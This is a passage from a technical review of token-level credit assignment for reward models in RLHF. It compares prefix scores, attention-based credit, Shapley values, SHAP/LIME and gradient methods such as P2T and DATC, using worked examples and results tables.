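| *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* | causal decoders, 0.6B to 32B | half the response | preference label | yes | 48% to 60% accuracy |
| Rashid and colleagues | probably a bidirectional encoder | 25% to 75% of a summary | two human judges | yes | 43% to 50% agreement |
| Qiu and colleagues | causal decoder, 7B | up to a third of at most 192 tokens | own final score | yes | barely any correlation |
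| Sun and colleagues | causal decoder, 7B | 256 tokens | own final score | yes | substantial correlation |
| Quamar and colleagues | bidirectional encoder, 0.3B | 32 to 96 of 128 tokens | own final score | not stated | correlation of 0.51 to 0.97 |

The type of network may matter most. Quamar and colleagues used DeBERTa, a bidirectional encoder. It has no causal mask, so every position draws on the whole text, and scoring a prefix requires running the network again on the shortened text. DeBERTa reward models normally read the score at a special marker at the start of the input, and the tokenizer normally adds another marker at the end, even when the text is a prefix. The scalar head therefore reads from the same position as in training, and the input is unusual only because the text breaks off early.

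When a score is read in the middle of a causal decoder's pass, the head is also applied at a position it wasn't trained on. It receives the hidden state of an ordinary word, but in training it received only that of the last token. A plausible hypothesis is that prefix scores are informative when the head reads from a position it was trained on, and much less informative elsewhere. If so, an encoder's prefix score would measure the text as if it ended with the prefix.

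Appending an end token to the prefix would do the same for a decoder. None of these studies reports doing so, but it can happen unnoticed. Many reward models take conversations in a fixed format, and the software that applies the format often adds an end marker after the assistant's turn. Sun and colleagues used a decoder, so their result fits the hypothesis only if this happened to the prefixes they scored. Otherwise, it is evidence against the hypothesis.

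The decoding experiments of Rashid and colleagues give the hypothesis some indirect support. They tested an existing method that adds an ordinary reward model's prefix score to each candidate token's log-probability. With DeBERTa reward models, the method raised the average final reward from −0.11 to 1.57 on summaries and from −1.42 to −0.97 on dialogue, compared with unguided sampling. With a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder as the reward model, the reward on general instructions rose only from −0.18 to 0.01. In English-to-German translation, with another decoder as the reward model, guidance lowered the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4, a drop within the margin of error. The type of reward model is only one possible cause of these differences, because the tasks and language models also differed, and on the first three tasks the guided method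 always took the top-scoring token while the unguided one sampled.

Their test with human judges suggests the opposite if it used one of the DeBERTa models, which seems likely for that task. But the test was very small, and judging which fragment is more promising is different from predicting a model's score.

Comparing a prefix score with the model's own final score is an easier test than comparing it with human preferences, because any quirk of the reward model, such as a bias toward lists, raises both scores and increases their correlation. The harder test can't explain the decoders' near-chance accuracies, however, because their final scores matched the preference labels about 90% of the time. If score gaps are roughly normally distributed and the two kinds of error are independent, 52% accuracy in the middle of a response and 90% at the end imply a correlation of only about 0.08 between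 a pair's middle and final gaps. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 0.36.

Mixing prompts can inflate the correlation between partial and final scores, because some prompts lead to low scores of both kinds for every response. If half of the variation in each score came from the prompt and the rest were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.5 even though the prefix score didn't help predict which response was better. Only differences within a prompt matter for RED, and Quamar and colleagues don't state whether they compared responses within a prompt, so their correlation of 0.51 after the first block may mean little. The later correlation of 0.97 is harder to explain this way, but by then the prefix covers three quarters of the longest possible response.

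The accuracy of prefix scores probably depends more on when the decisive content appears than on prefix length. A refusal is visible in the first sentence, which helps on prompts about hacking and on much of HH-RLHF. Sun and colleagues scored much longer prefixes than Qiu and colleagues, which may account for part of the difference between their results. But the decoders in the first row of the table saw half of each response, in a dataset with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, and most still performed near chance.

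A direct test would be to cut every response in a set of held-out pairs in half and score each half twice with the same causal reward model, once at its last word and once at an end token placed after it. None of these works reports this comparison.

RED places no end token after its prefixes, so the closest match among these measurements is the decoders in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*. Their scores halfway through a response were near chance up to 8 billion parameters and modestly informative above that. A developer could instead place an end token after every prefix. The network can reuse its computation for the shared text, so this would roughly double the number of tokens to process. The jump at the end token would disappear, because the score after the last word would already be the final score. But the model would then score each prefix as if the response ended there,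 so a word such as "and" would probably still get a negative reward for leaving a sentence unfinished.

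## How does attention split the final score among tokens?

Attention Based Credit (ABC), introduced by Chan and colleagues in 2024, divides the reward model's final score among the response tokens in proportion to the model's attention weights. Unlike RED, it doesn't use the scalar head's outputs at earlier tokens.

### From attention weights to rewards

In each layer of a transformer, every position collects information from itself and from the positions before it. The network computes a query vector $q$ for the collecting position and a key vector $k_i$ for each position $i$ that it can draw on. The attention weight on position $i$ depends on how well the two match:

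$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The weights are all positive and sum to 1. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own queries and keys.

ABC takes the weights from the last layer, with the end token as the collecting position. It averages them over the heads, drops the weights on the prompt and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 over the response. If $\alpha_t$ is the resulting weight on token $t$, the token's reward is

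$$\hat r_t = \beta_c\, \alpha_t\, r(x,y) + (1-\beta_c)\, r_t^{\text{sparse}}$$

RED later borrowed the mixing weight $\beta_c$. The token rewards always sum to the final score, so the prompt has no leftover term as it does in RED. Chan and colleagues first write the method as adding $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$ to the sparse reward, which would double the total, and then use the mixture to keep the total constant.

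They chose the last layer because they considered it the most relevant to the final prediction, and they left open whether particular heads or layers would work better. Extracting the weights adds almost no computation, because the reward model already computes them to produce its score. Some fast implementations of attention never store the weights, so the software has to recompute them, but only for the end token in one layer.

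The table applies ABC to two responses, "It is Canberra" (score 2.0) and "It is Sydney" (score −2.0), using the same invented attention weights for both.

| Token | Attention weight | Score 2.0, $\beta_c = 1$ | Score 2.0, $\beta_c = 0.5$ | Score −2.0, $\beta_c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| is | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Canberra / Sydney | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
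| end token | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

"It" gets a reward of 1.0 in the correct answer and −1.0 in the wrong one, although the text up to that point is identical. RED would give "It" the same reward in both, because it uses the change in score when a token is added, which depends only on the text so far. An ABC reward depends on the whole response, so it is available only once the response is finished.

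### Every token gets the sign of the whole

Because attention weights are never negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. Suppose a response explains a medicine correctly and then recommends a dangerous dose, and the reward model scores it −2.0. If 60% of the attention weight falls on the explanation and the rest on the dangerous advice, the explanation gets −1.2 and the advice gets −0.8. In a response with a positive score, a harmful sentence would get a positive reward, which would increase with the attention it received.

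Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that it is less harmful than it could be, because a response with both good and bad parts should score close to zero, which makes all its token rewards small. But the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. If every score for the Australia prompt were 4 points lower, "It is Canberra" would score −2.0 and each of its tokens would get a negative reward, whereas RED's differences would stay the same. The argument therefore works only if the developer has set zero near the score of a mediocre response.

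PPO can reinforce tokens even when their rewards are negative. It compares the rewards with the value model's predictions, and a value model trained on ABC rewards can learn to predict negative ones. If the correct explanation raises the predicted rewards for the rest of the response, its advantage can be positive. The value model has to make this correction, since the ABC rewards contain no information about which parts of the response were good.

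### Attention from other models

Chan and colleagues also tested ABC-D (for decoder), a variant that takes the attention weights from the policy instead of the reward model. One version averages the policy's attention over the generation, and the other uses the weights from the step that predicts the final token. They expected both versions to work less well than ABC, but thought that a capable language model's attention might still favor important words over prepositions and filler. The reward model has no influence on this split, so ABC-D would divide a helpfulness score and a harm score for the same response in the same proportions.

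Researchers had used attention for credit assignment before ABC. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier method, SECRET, which trains a separate model to predict the sign of the reward. That model's attention weights then supplement the reward when an agent learns a new task. ABC avoids this extra training because the reward model already exists.

### Does attention weight measure contribution?

An attention weight determines how much of a position's information the network collects, but it does not show what that information does to the score. At the end token, each head adds up vectors from the positions it draws on, multiplied by their weights. If the later steps of the last layer are ignored, position $i$ adds

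$$a_i\,(w \cdot u_i)$$

to the score, where $u_i$ is the vector from position $i$ and $w$ holds the weights of the scalar head. ABC keeps $a_i$ and drops the second factor, which can be large, small or negative. A token with a weight of 0.3 and a second factor of 0.1 adds 0.03 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a factor of −5 takes away 0.5. ABC would give the first token three times as much credit as the second, with the same sign.

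ABC's formula also uses only the last layer's attention weights, although the end token has already collected information in every earlier layer. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection and the one about signs in *SCAR*, which proposes Shapley values as a replacement. They add that attention weights were never designed to allocate credit fairly, and that researchers disagree about whether these weights explain a model's output at all.

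The disagreement dates from 2019, when Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explained a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. Most of their models were recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and then used a single attention layer to combine the hidden states.

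Attention weights agreed only weakly with two other measures of a word's importance. For positive and negative movie reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37. The correlation between attention weight and the change in the prediction when the word was left out averaged about 0.3. For posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were below 0.15. The two other measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

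The predictions also changed little even when the weights changed a lot. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that emphasized "was" and produced the same prediction. Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A network learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

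They then tested whether the learned weights were useful outside the original network by training a simple classifier that processed each word without its context and combined the results using fixed weights. On movie reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent network's attention weights. It fell to 0.700 with weights from a model trained to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. The attention weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

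Another of their tests limits the evidence on both sides. Forcing the recurrent network to use equal weights barely changed its accuracy on news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention weights mattered little for that task. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that random attention weights do little harm in text classification, but equal weights substantially degrade a translation model. Results from classifiers may therefore not carry over to networks that depend on attention, such as transformers, where attention is the only way to move information between positions.

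Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can provide one plausible explanation of a prediction. ABC needs a stronger claim, because it uses the attention weights as exact shares of a reward. For that purpose, the weak correlations, which both sides accept, are the more relevant finding. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite Jain and Wallace in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* when explaining why they turned to other attribution methods.

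Another result from Jain and Wallace suggests why the correlations were weak. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation with the gradient measure on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at a word also contains information about the surrounding words, so attention to that position is not attention to that word alone. The same is true of a transformer's last layer, where each token's hidden state includes information from all the earlier tokens, passed through dozens of layers.

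### Attention sinks

In many transformers, much of the attention weight falls on tokens with little content, such as the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that a head's weights have to sum to 1, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

ABC's rescaling removes a sink at the start of the prompt, but the split can then depend on very little attention. If 90% of the end token's attention falls on the prompt, a response token with 5% of the total receives half of the reward. Rescaling does not remove sinks inside the response, such as punctuation marks or line breaks.

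Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, state that a large fraction of attention in reasoning models goes to filler, formatting and ideas that the model later abandons. Like ABC-D, their method, FlowTracer, assigns credit using the policy's own attention, but it follows that attention over several steps. It treats attention weights as links between tokens, keeps only the routes that lead from the question to the answer, and gives more credit to tokens that many of these routes pass through.

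The tokens with the most credit were often punctuation marks, line breaks and repeated variable names. To test whether these mattered, Dong and colleagues blocked attention to 20% of the tokens in solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and let the model generate again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the highest-ranked tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked the lowest-ranked ones. The experiment used a language model and FlowTracer's scores rather than a reward model and raw attention weights, but it shows that a full stop or a line break can be important to the computation. This is probably because the network gathers information about the preceding text at those tokens.

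High attention on a full stop may therefore mean that the sentence before it mattered, but ABC would give the reward to the full stop, a token that almost any writer would have chosen at that point. With PPO this error is fairly small, because each token's advantage also includes later rewards. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward on the full stop has a weight of about 0.6 in the advantage of a token ten positions earlier. The error is more serious if the full stop's position holds information from several sentences, or if it is a true sink and holds nothing relevant.

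### Measurements on reward models

Jain and Wallace removed input tokens one at a time from recurrent networks and compared the changes in output with the attention weights. No published study appears to have done the same with a reward model's score for a response. The two closest studies took coarser measurements.

*Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and divided each prompt and response into ten equal parts. Attention accumulated steadily over the ten parts when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the later parts when it ranked a pair wrongly. ABC would therefore concentrate the mistaken reward near the end of misjudged responses.

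Zang also masked increasing amounts of the text, starting from the beginning. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after 80% of the text was hidden. This could be because the late tokens that receive much of the attention determine the score, or because the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair follow the same conversation. That conversation often makes up much of the text, and hiding it should have little effect on which response scores higher. Zang attributes the emphasis on late tokens to the causal mask, but the mask allows the end token to draw on every earlier position.

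In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two public reward models with 8 billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The final score is an exact sum of contributions from all the layers, so Nadaf ranked the network's components by how much each adds. Nadaf then compared this ranking with the effect of replacing a component's activations for the preferred response with those for the rejected one. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a component's apparent contribution did not predict how much the score depended on it.

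In a pair of responses that tested correctness, interventions in attention layers 9, 11 and 14 of 32 changed Skywork's score the most, by 13 to 16 points each. This supports the objection that it is a mistake for ABC to use only the last layer. But the comparison used a single pair of responses for each category and model, and it measured the effects of the network's components rather than of individual tokens.

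### Finding the first wrong step

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* contains the only direct comparison of ABC with prefix scores. It uses ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognize that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones, so a method that called every solution correct would get zero.

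Both methods used the same reward model, a Llama 3.1 8B network trained on mathematical solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was correct. For prefix scores, the test compared the score at the end of each step with the score at the end of the previous one. For ABC, it compared the sums of the token rewards from the start of the solution to the end of each step. The rule and threshold for calling a step wrong were chosen separately for each method, using the GSM8K part of the benchmark.

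| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| Prefix scores | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |

Prefix scores did better on all four parts. For comparison, the best process reward model in the test, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on labels for individual steps, averaged 78.3.

ABC may score low partly because all its token rewards have the same sign. The change in the running total over a step is the final score multiplied by the step's share of the attention. If the final score is negative, every step lowers the running total, and only the amount of attention can distinguish the wrong step from the correct ones before it. Long steps also tend to collect more attention because they contain more tokens. Since the training labels depended on the final answer, the end token may have attended mainly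 to where that answer appears, which is often far from the first mistake.

The comparison favors prefix scores because this reward model had extra training to make its prefix scores predict its final score. ABC is meant for reward models without such training, which may also have changed the attention weights that ABC relies on. The subject of the training data also mattered. A model with the same extra training, but on general preference data instead of mathematics, averaged only 23.7 with prefix scores, slightly below ABC's average on the mathematics model.

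The paper reports no ProcessBench results for either method with an ordinary reward model. In its measurements, most ordinary models' prefix scores were near chance halfway through a response, so RED's 20-point advantage in this test is not evidence that it would assign credit better than ABC with such a model.

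## Do Shapley values or gradients give better token credit than attention?

ABC gives every token a reward with the same sign as the final score. Shapley values and gradients measure how the score changes when part of the text changes, so they can show that one phrase raised it and another lowered it. However, most of the published methods that use them discard the signs before training the policy.

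### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are units of a response, such as tokens, phrases or sentences, and the winnings are the final score. Let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score for a text that contains only the units in the set $S$. A unit's contribution is the change in $v$ when that unit joins. Because the change depends on which units are already there, the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the $N$ units could join:

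$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $P$ is the set of all units, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ join before unit $i$.

Suppose the response that explains a medicine correctly and then recommends a dangerous dose also has a closing line that tells the reader to ask a pharmacist. Alone, the explanation scores 1.2, the dose −3.0 and the closing line 0. In pairs, the explanation and the dose score −2.4, the explanation and the closing line 1.6, and the dose and the closing line −2.4. The whole response scores −2.0, and an empty text counts as 0.

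| Order of joining | Explanation | Dose | Closing line |
|---|---|---|---|
| explanation, dose, closing line | 1.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| explanation, closing line, dose | 1.2 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| dose, explanation, closing line | 0.6 | −3.0 | 0.4 |
| dose, closing line, explanation | 0.4 | −3.0 | 0.6 |
| closing line, explanation, dose | 1.6 | −3.6 | 0.0 |
| closing line, dose, explanation | 0.4 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
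| Average (Shapley value) | 0.9 | −3.2 | 0.3 |

Every row adds up to −2.0, and so do the averages. The explanation gets a positive reward even though the whole response scores badly, which is impossible under ABC. The first row follows the order in which the response was written, so its rewards are the ones RED would give if its prefix scores matched the scores of these partial texts.

The Shapley value is the only rule that always distributes the full total, gives equal credit to units that contribute equally, gives no credit to a unit that never changes the score, and, when two games are added together, gives each unit the sum of its credits from the two games. These properties make the split fair relative to $v$, but they don't make $v$ a good measure of the quality of a partial text.

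The signs of the rewards can also depend on the arbitrary zero of the reward model's scale. If every score in the example were 3 points lower but the empty text still counted as zero, each unit would lose 1 point, and the explanation would get −0.1. Using the reward model's own score for the empty text as the starting value avoids this. The rewards then add up to the final score minus the empty text's score.

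### SCAR

Shapley Credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR), which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses Shapley values as rewards in PPO. The software places each unit's value on the unit's last token and mixes the result with the sparse reward. The Shapley part had a weight of 1.0 for summaries and 0.8 for the other two tasks.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of units, which means $2^N$ calls to the reward model for $N$ units. For a 53-token summary with each token as a unit, that is about 9 quadrillion calls. SCAR reduces the number by using larger units in longer responses. It uses single tokens only in very short responses, phrases identified by a grammatical parser in medium-length ones, and whole sentences in long ones.

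It also replaces Shapley values with Owen values, which put the units in nested groups and count only the orders in which the members of a group join one after another. The number of calls then grows with $N^2$ instead of $2^N$. If the explanation and the dose form a group in the medicine example, four of the six orders remain, and the values become 0.95, −3.15 and 0.20. Koo and colleagues, who use the same shortcut, state that Owen values equal Shapley values, but the two differ slightly in this example.

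SCAR scores a subset $S$ of units by keeping them in their original positions and filling the other positions with blanks. Cao and colleagues say that $v(S)$ would ideally be the expected score when the policy rewrites the missing parts, but this would require generating many new texts for every subset.

Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with the sparse reward, ABC and an even split of the final score over all tokens. The table gives the average reward on test prompts over five runs. It omits ABC, which scored below SCAR on all three tasks.

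| Task | Policy | Sparse reward | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-2 small | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Pythia 1B | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful dialogue | OpenLLaMA 7B | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On film reviews, the even split produced more than a third of SCAR's gain without any information about which words mattered. The reward for that task also came from a sentiment classifier, not a model of human preferences, so the small gain on dialogue is more relevant to ordinary RLHF.

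These scores come from the same models that supplied the rewards, so they could partly reflect overfitting to those models. Independent language models also chose SCAR's output more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose SCAR's summaries over ABC's in 60.3% of comparisons and over those from sparse rewards in 61.2%. The margins were smaller on dialogue, where GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's responses over ABC's in 54.9% of comparisons and over those from sparse rewards in 56.3%.

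In one film review, SCAR gave negative rewards to "disturbing to sit through" and positive rewards to "powerful" (2.2) and "moving" (4.0). It gave the end token zero, while ABC put much of the reward on the final full stop.

On the summarization task, 1,000 training steps on one A100 processor took 48 hours with tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. Training rewards were similar, although this comparison used a single run of each. At equal computing time, the phrase version reached higher rewards than ABC, and the token version reached lower ones.

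### Scoring texts with gaps

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, argues that earlier methods produce inaccurate rewards because the reward model wasn't trained on partial responses. Zhang, who co-wrote the SCAR paper, presents SCAR as the solution. But SCAR also scores partial responses, and Cao and colleagues list among its limitations the assumption that a reward model can score them meaningfully.

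SCAR has one advantage over RED. It runs the reward model separately on each altered text, so it can use the score at the end of the text, where training constrained it.

Prefixes at least read like normal openings, but the altered texts can contain sentences with blanks in place of the verb and object, which resemble nothing in an ordinary preference dataset. A reward model that has learned to penalize garbled text might give a much lower score when a word such as "is" is removed. That word would then get credit for keeping the sentence grammatical, whether or not it made the answer better. Using larger units reduces this risk, because a response can still read normally with a whole sentence missing.

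### SHAP and LIME with tuned weights

Koo and colleagues also remove tokens and observe the score, using two general methods for explaining a model's output. Both approximate the reward model around one response by a sum:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is present and 0 if a mask replaces it, and $\phi_0$ is the score of the fully masked text. SHAP and LIME both score masked versions of the response and fit the numbers $\phi_i$ to the results. SHAP weights the masked versions so that each $\phi_i$ is a Shapley value, while LIME gives more weight to versions close to the original.

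The fitted values can be positive or negative, but the next step turns them into positive shares with a softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies each share by the final score, so every token's reward has the same sign as that score, as in ABC.

When a response has a negative score, the softmax can give the largest penalty to the best part of it. The medicine example's values of 0.9, −3.2 and 0.3 become shares of 64%, 1% and 35%. Multiplying these by the final score of −2.0 gives the correct explanation −1.28 and the dangerous dose only −0.02. If all the token scores are close to zero, as they might be in a long response, the softmax spreads the reward almost evenly.

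Koo and colleagues combine these rewards with the sparse reward, and in some versions with attention, using weights that add up to 1. They choose the weights by Bayesian optimization. In each trial, they train the policy briefly on 80 examples with one set of weights and measure the average reward on validation prompts. They then use a statistical model of the results so far to pick the next set. After 25 trials, they run full PPO training with the best weights.

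The next table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model to the model before reinforcement learning, corrected for response length. The model had 7 billion parameters for helpful dialogue and 3 billion for UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

| Token rewards | Helpful dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention, as in ABC | 51.4% | 61.4% |
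| SHAP, fixed weight | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 54.4% | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned weights | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned weights | 51.0% | 59.6% |

With a fixed weight, SHAP and LIME did better than attention on dialogue but worse on UltraFeedback, so neither approach was consistently better. The tuned combination of SHAP and LIME did best on both datasets, but Koo and colleagues did not tune a version with attention alone, so the tuning could explain the gain. Adding attention to the combination lowered the result, even though the optimizer could have set attention's weight to zero. This suggests that 25 trials were too few to find the right weights, which is also Koo and colleagues' explanation.

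The dense rewards did make the value model's prediction error during PPO much lower than it was with the sparse reward. However, the method takes a lot of compute. Koo and colleagues give an upper bound of $k^2$ reward-model passes for a response of $k$ tokens, and the trials together add one more pass through the training data.

### Estimating a token's effect from gradients

A gradient gives an estimate for every token at once. A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each input token. The gradient of the score with respect to that vector shows how fast the score would change if the vector moved slightly in any direction. Process-to-Token attribution (P2T), from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, uses it to estimate what would happen if a neutral "null" token replaced token $i$:

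$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

$E$ is the list of embeddings, $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the null token. Computing the left side would take an extra run of the reward model for each token. The right side is a first-order Taylor approximation, which takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole text.

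The approximation assumes the score changes linearly between the original text and the altered one. That assumption may not hold, because swapping a token is a large jump in the embedding space. But the reward model never has to score a text with missing tokens.

Even without approximation error, removing one token at a time gives different results from Shapley values. Suppose a response names Canberra twice and either mention is enough for a score of 2.0. Removing one mention leaves the score unchanged, so each gets zero credit, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.0.

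Wu and colleagues apply P2T to the step scores of a process reward model. For a token in step $s$, with step score $R_s$, the reward is

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}$$

This uses only the size of a token's influence, so a token that lowered the score of a correct step still gets a positive reward, and the more it lowered the score, the larger the reward. With the paper's setting of $\eta = 0.5$, the term $\eta\, w_i R_s$ adds an average of only 0.5% to the token rewards in a step of 100 tokens. Unlike the rewards in RED or SCAR, these token rewards do not sum to the original score, because every token first gets the full $R_s$. GRPO then adds $R_i$ to the advantage it computes from the correctness of the final answer.

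With this addition, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.0% to 53.8%. Giving every token its step's full score reached 50.6%, so splitting the score accounted for 3.2 of the 5.8 points. P2T also raised the average by 2.5 to 9.4 points in the other text-only settings. On another 7-billion-parameter model, P2T averaged 40.7% on mathematics and programming tests, compared with 36.0% for PRIME, which trains a token-level reward model during the run, and 38.4% for SPRO, which derives token rewards from the policy's own probabilities.

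The choice of null token mattered about as much as the split. The padding token gave 53.8%, a vector of zeros gave 51.4%, and the end-of-turn token gave 50.3%, which was slightly worse than no split. Wu and colleagues suggest that the end-of-turn token carries information about whether the response is complete, so inserting it does more than remove content.

It is unclear which formula produced these results. The version Wu and colleagues presented at the CVPR 2026 conference used a softmax of the signed scores instead of their absolute values. For a wrong step, this gives the most harmful token the smallest extra penalty, which is the same fault as in the softmax of Koo and colleagues. A revision from October 2026 replaced the formula, but the main results stayed the same to the decimal.

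The revision also reports that a version with signs did worse, at 52.6% against 53.8%. But the conference version reports the same two numbers for a comparison between two ways of estimating the gradient, so they are weak evidence against using signs.

### Using P2T with a sequence-level reward model

The gradient formula works with any differentiable score, including the final score of a sequence-level reward model. The software starts the backward pass from the end token and computes how much each earlier token influences the score.

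The rest of the method transfers less well to sequence-level reward models. In a process reward model, a positive score means a correct step and a negative score means a wrong one. A sequence-level model's zero is arbitrary, so multiplying influence by the score can turn rewards into penalties, as in ABC. There are also no step scores to divide, so the shares have to cover the whole response. This makes them much smaller, and the term $R_s$ becomes the same for every token.

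In one experiment, P2T with a sequence-level model served as a baseline for a newer gradient method and performed almost the same as plain GRPO. The large gains in mathematics may therefore depend on the step scores.

### Weighting GRPO's shared advantage

*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces that newer method, DATC. It multiplies GRPO's shared advantage $A$ by a weight for each token, which is larger where the update should raise the reward more.

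P2T compares a token with a null token, while DATC compares it with the tokens the policy might have written instead. Let $f_t$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at position $t$, $W_b$ the embedding of candidate token $b$, and $p_b$ the policy's probability for it at that position. The estimated advantage of candidate $b$ over the policy's average choice is

$$C_b = f_t^\top \Big(W_b - \sum_c p_c W_c\Big)$$

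GRPO's update makes the sampled token $a$ more or less probable, which also changes the probabilities of its competitors. The estimated effect of raising the sampled token's probability is

$$d_t = \frac{p_a C_a - \sum_b p_b^2\, C_b}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the scale GRPO uses to normalize rewards within a group of responses. A softmax over the $T$ tokens of the response then turns these numbers into weights:

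$$w_t = T \cdot \text{softmax}_t(A\, d_t / \tau), \qquad A_t = A\, w_t$$

The weights are positive and average 1, so they change neither the sign nor the average of the response's advantage. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues raised $\tau$ where necessary to keep each weight between 0.25 and 4.

In the Australia example, suppose the policy gives "Canberra" probability 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, and the gradient suggests that "Canberra" is worth 2 points more. With $\sigma = 1$, $d_t$ is 0.38 if the policy samples "Canberra". If the policy already gave "Canberra" probability 0.99, $d_t$ would be only 0.0004, because the policy would have almost nothing left to learn at that position.

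Suppose $d_t$ is zero for "It" and "is" and the response has an advantage of 1. After DATC standardizes the $d_t$ values within the response, "It" and "is" each get a weight of 0.29 and "Canberra" gets 2.42. The end token keeps a weight of 1, because DATC does not reweight end tokens and some formatting tokens. For "It is Sydney" with an advantage of −1, the same calculation gives "Sydney" an advantage of −2.42 and "It" an advantage of −0.29.

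DATC uses the signs of the gradients, but it cannot give two tokens in the same response advantages with opposite signs. A harmful phrase in a good response therefore still becomes more probable, though by less than the other phrases. Hu and colleagues prove that the weights increase the predicted reward, but the proof treats the outputs at each position as independent. In a real network, an update for one token also changes the outputs at other positions.

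The DATC experiments trained two families of models on UltraFeedback prompts, starting either from base models after light fine-tuning or from finished assistants. DATC had a higher average than GRPO on all four measures in all four settings, but the gains varied widely. The win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.4% to 49.6% for the Qwen3-14B base model, but only from 72.8% to 73.7% for the Qwen3-14B assistant, a gain smaller than the variation between DATC's three runs. DATC increased total processor time by 5.7% to 9.1%.

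At the end of training, the Llama base model wrote an average of 498 tokens with DATC and 605 with GRPO, so longer answers don't explain the gain in this setting. Hu and colleagues don't describe response length during training for the other settings.

They also compared several methods on the Qwen3-14B base model, using the same 8-billion-parameter sequence-level reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure win rates against reference answers, and MT-Bench uses a judge's score.

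| Method | Reward-model score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 10.87 | 37.4% | 28.5% | 7.70 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.4% | 29.7% | 7.66 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.2% | 22.3% | 6.93 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.6% | 39.3% | 7.99 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 10.73 | 32.6% | 27.0% | 7.51 |

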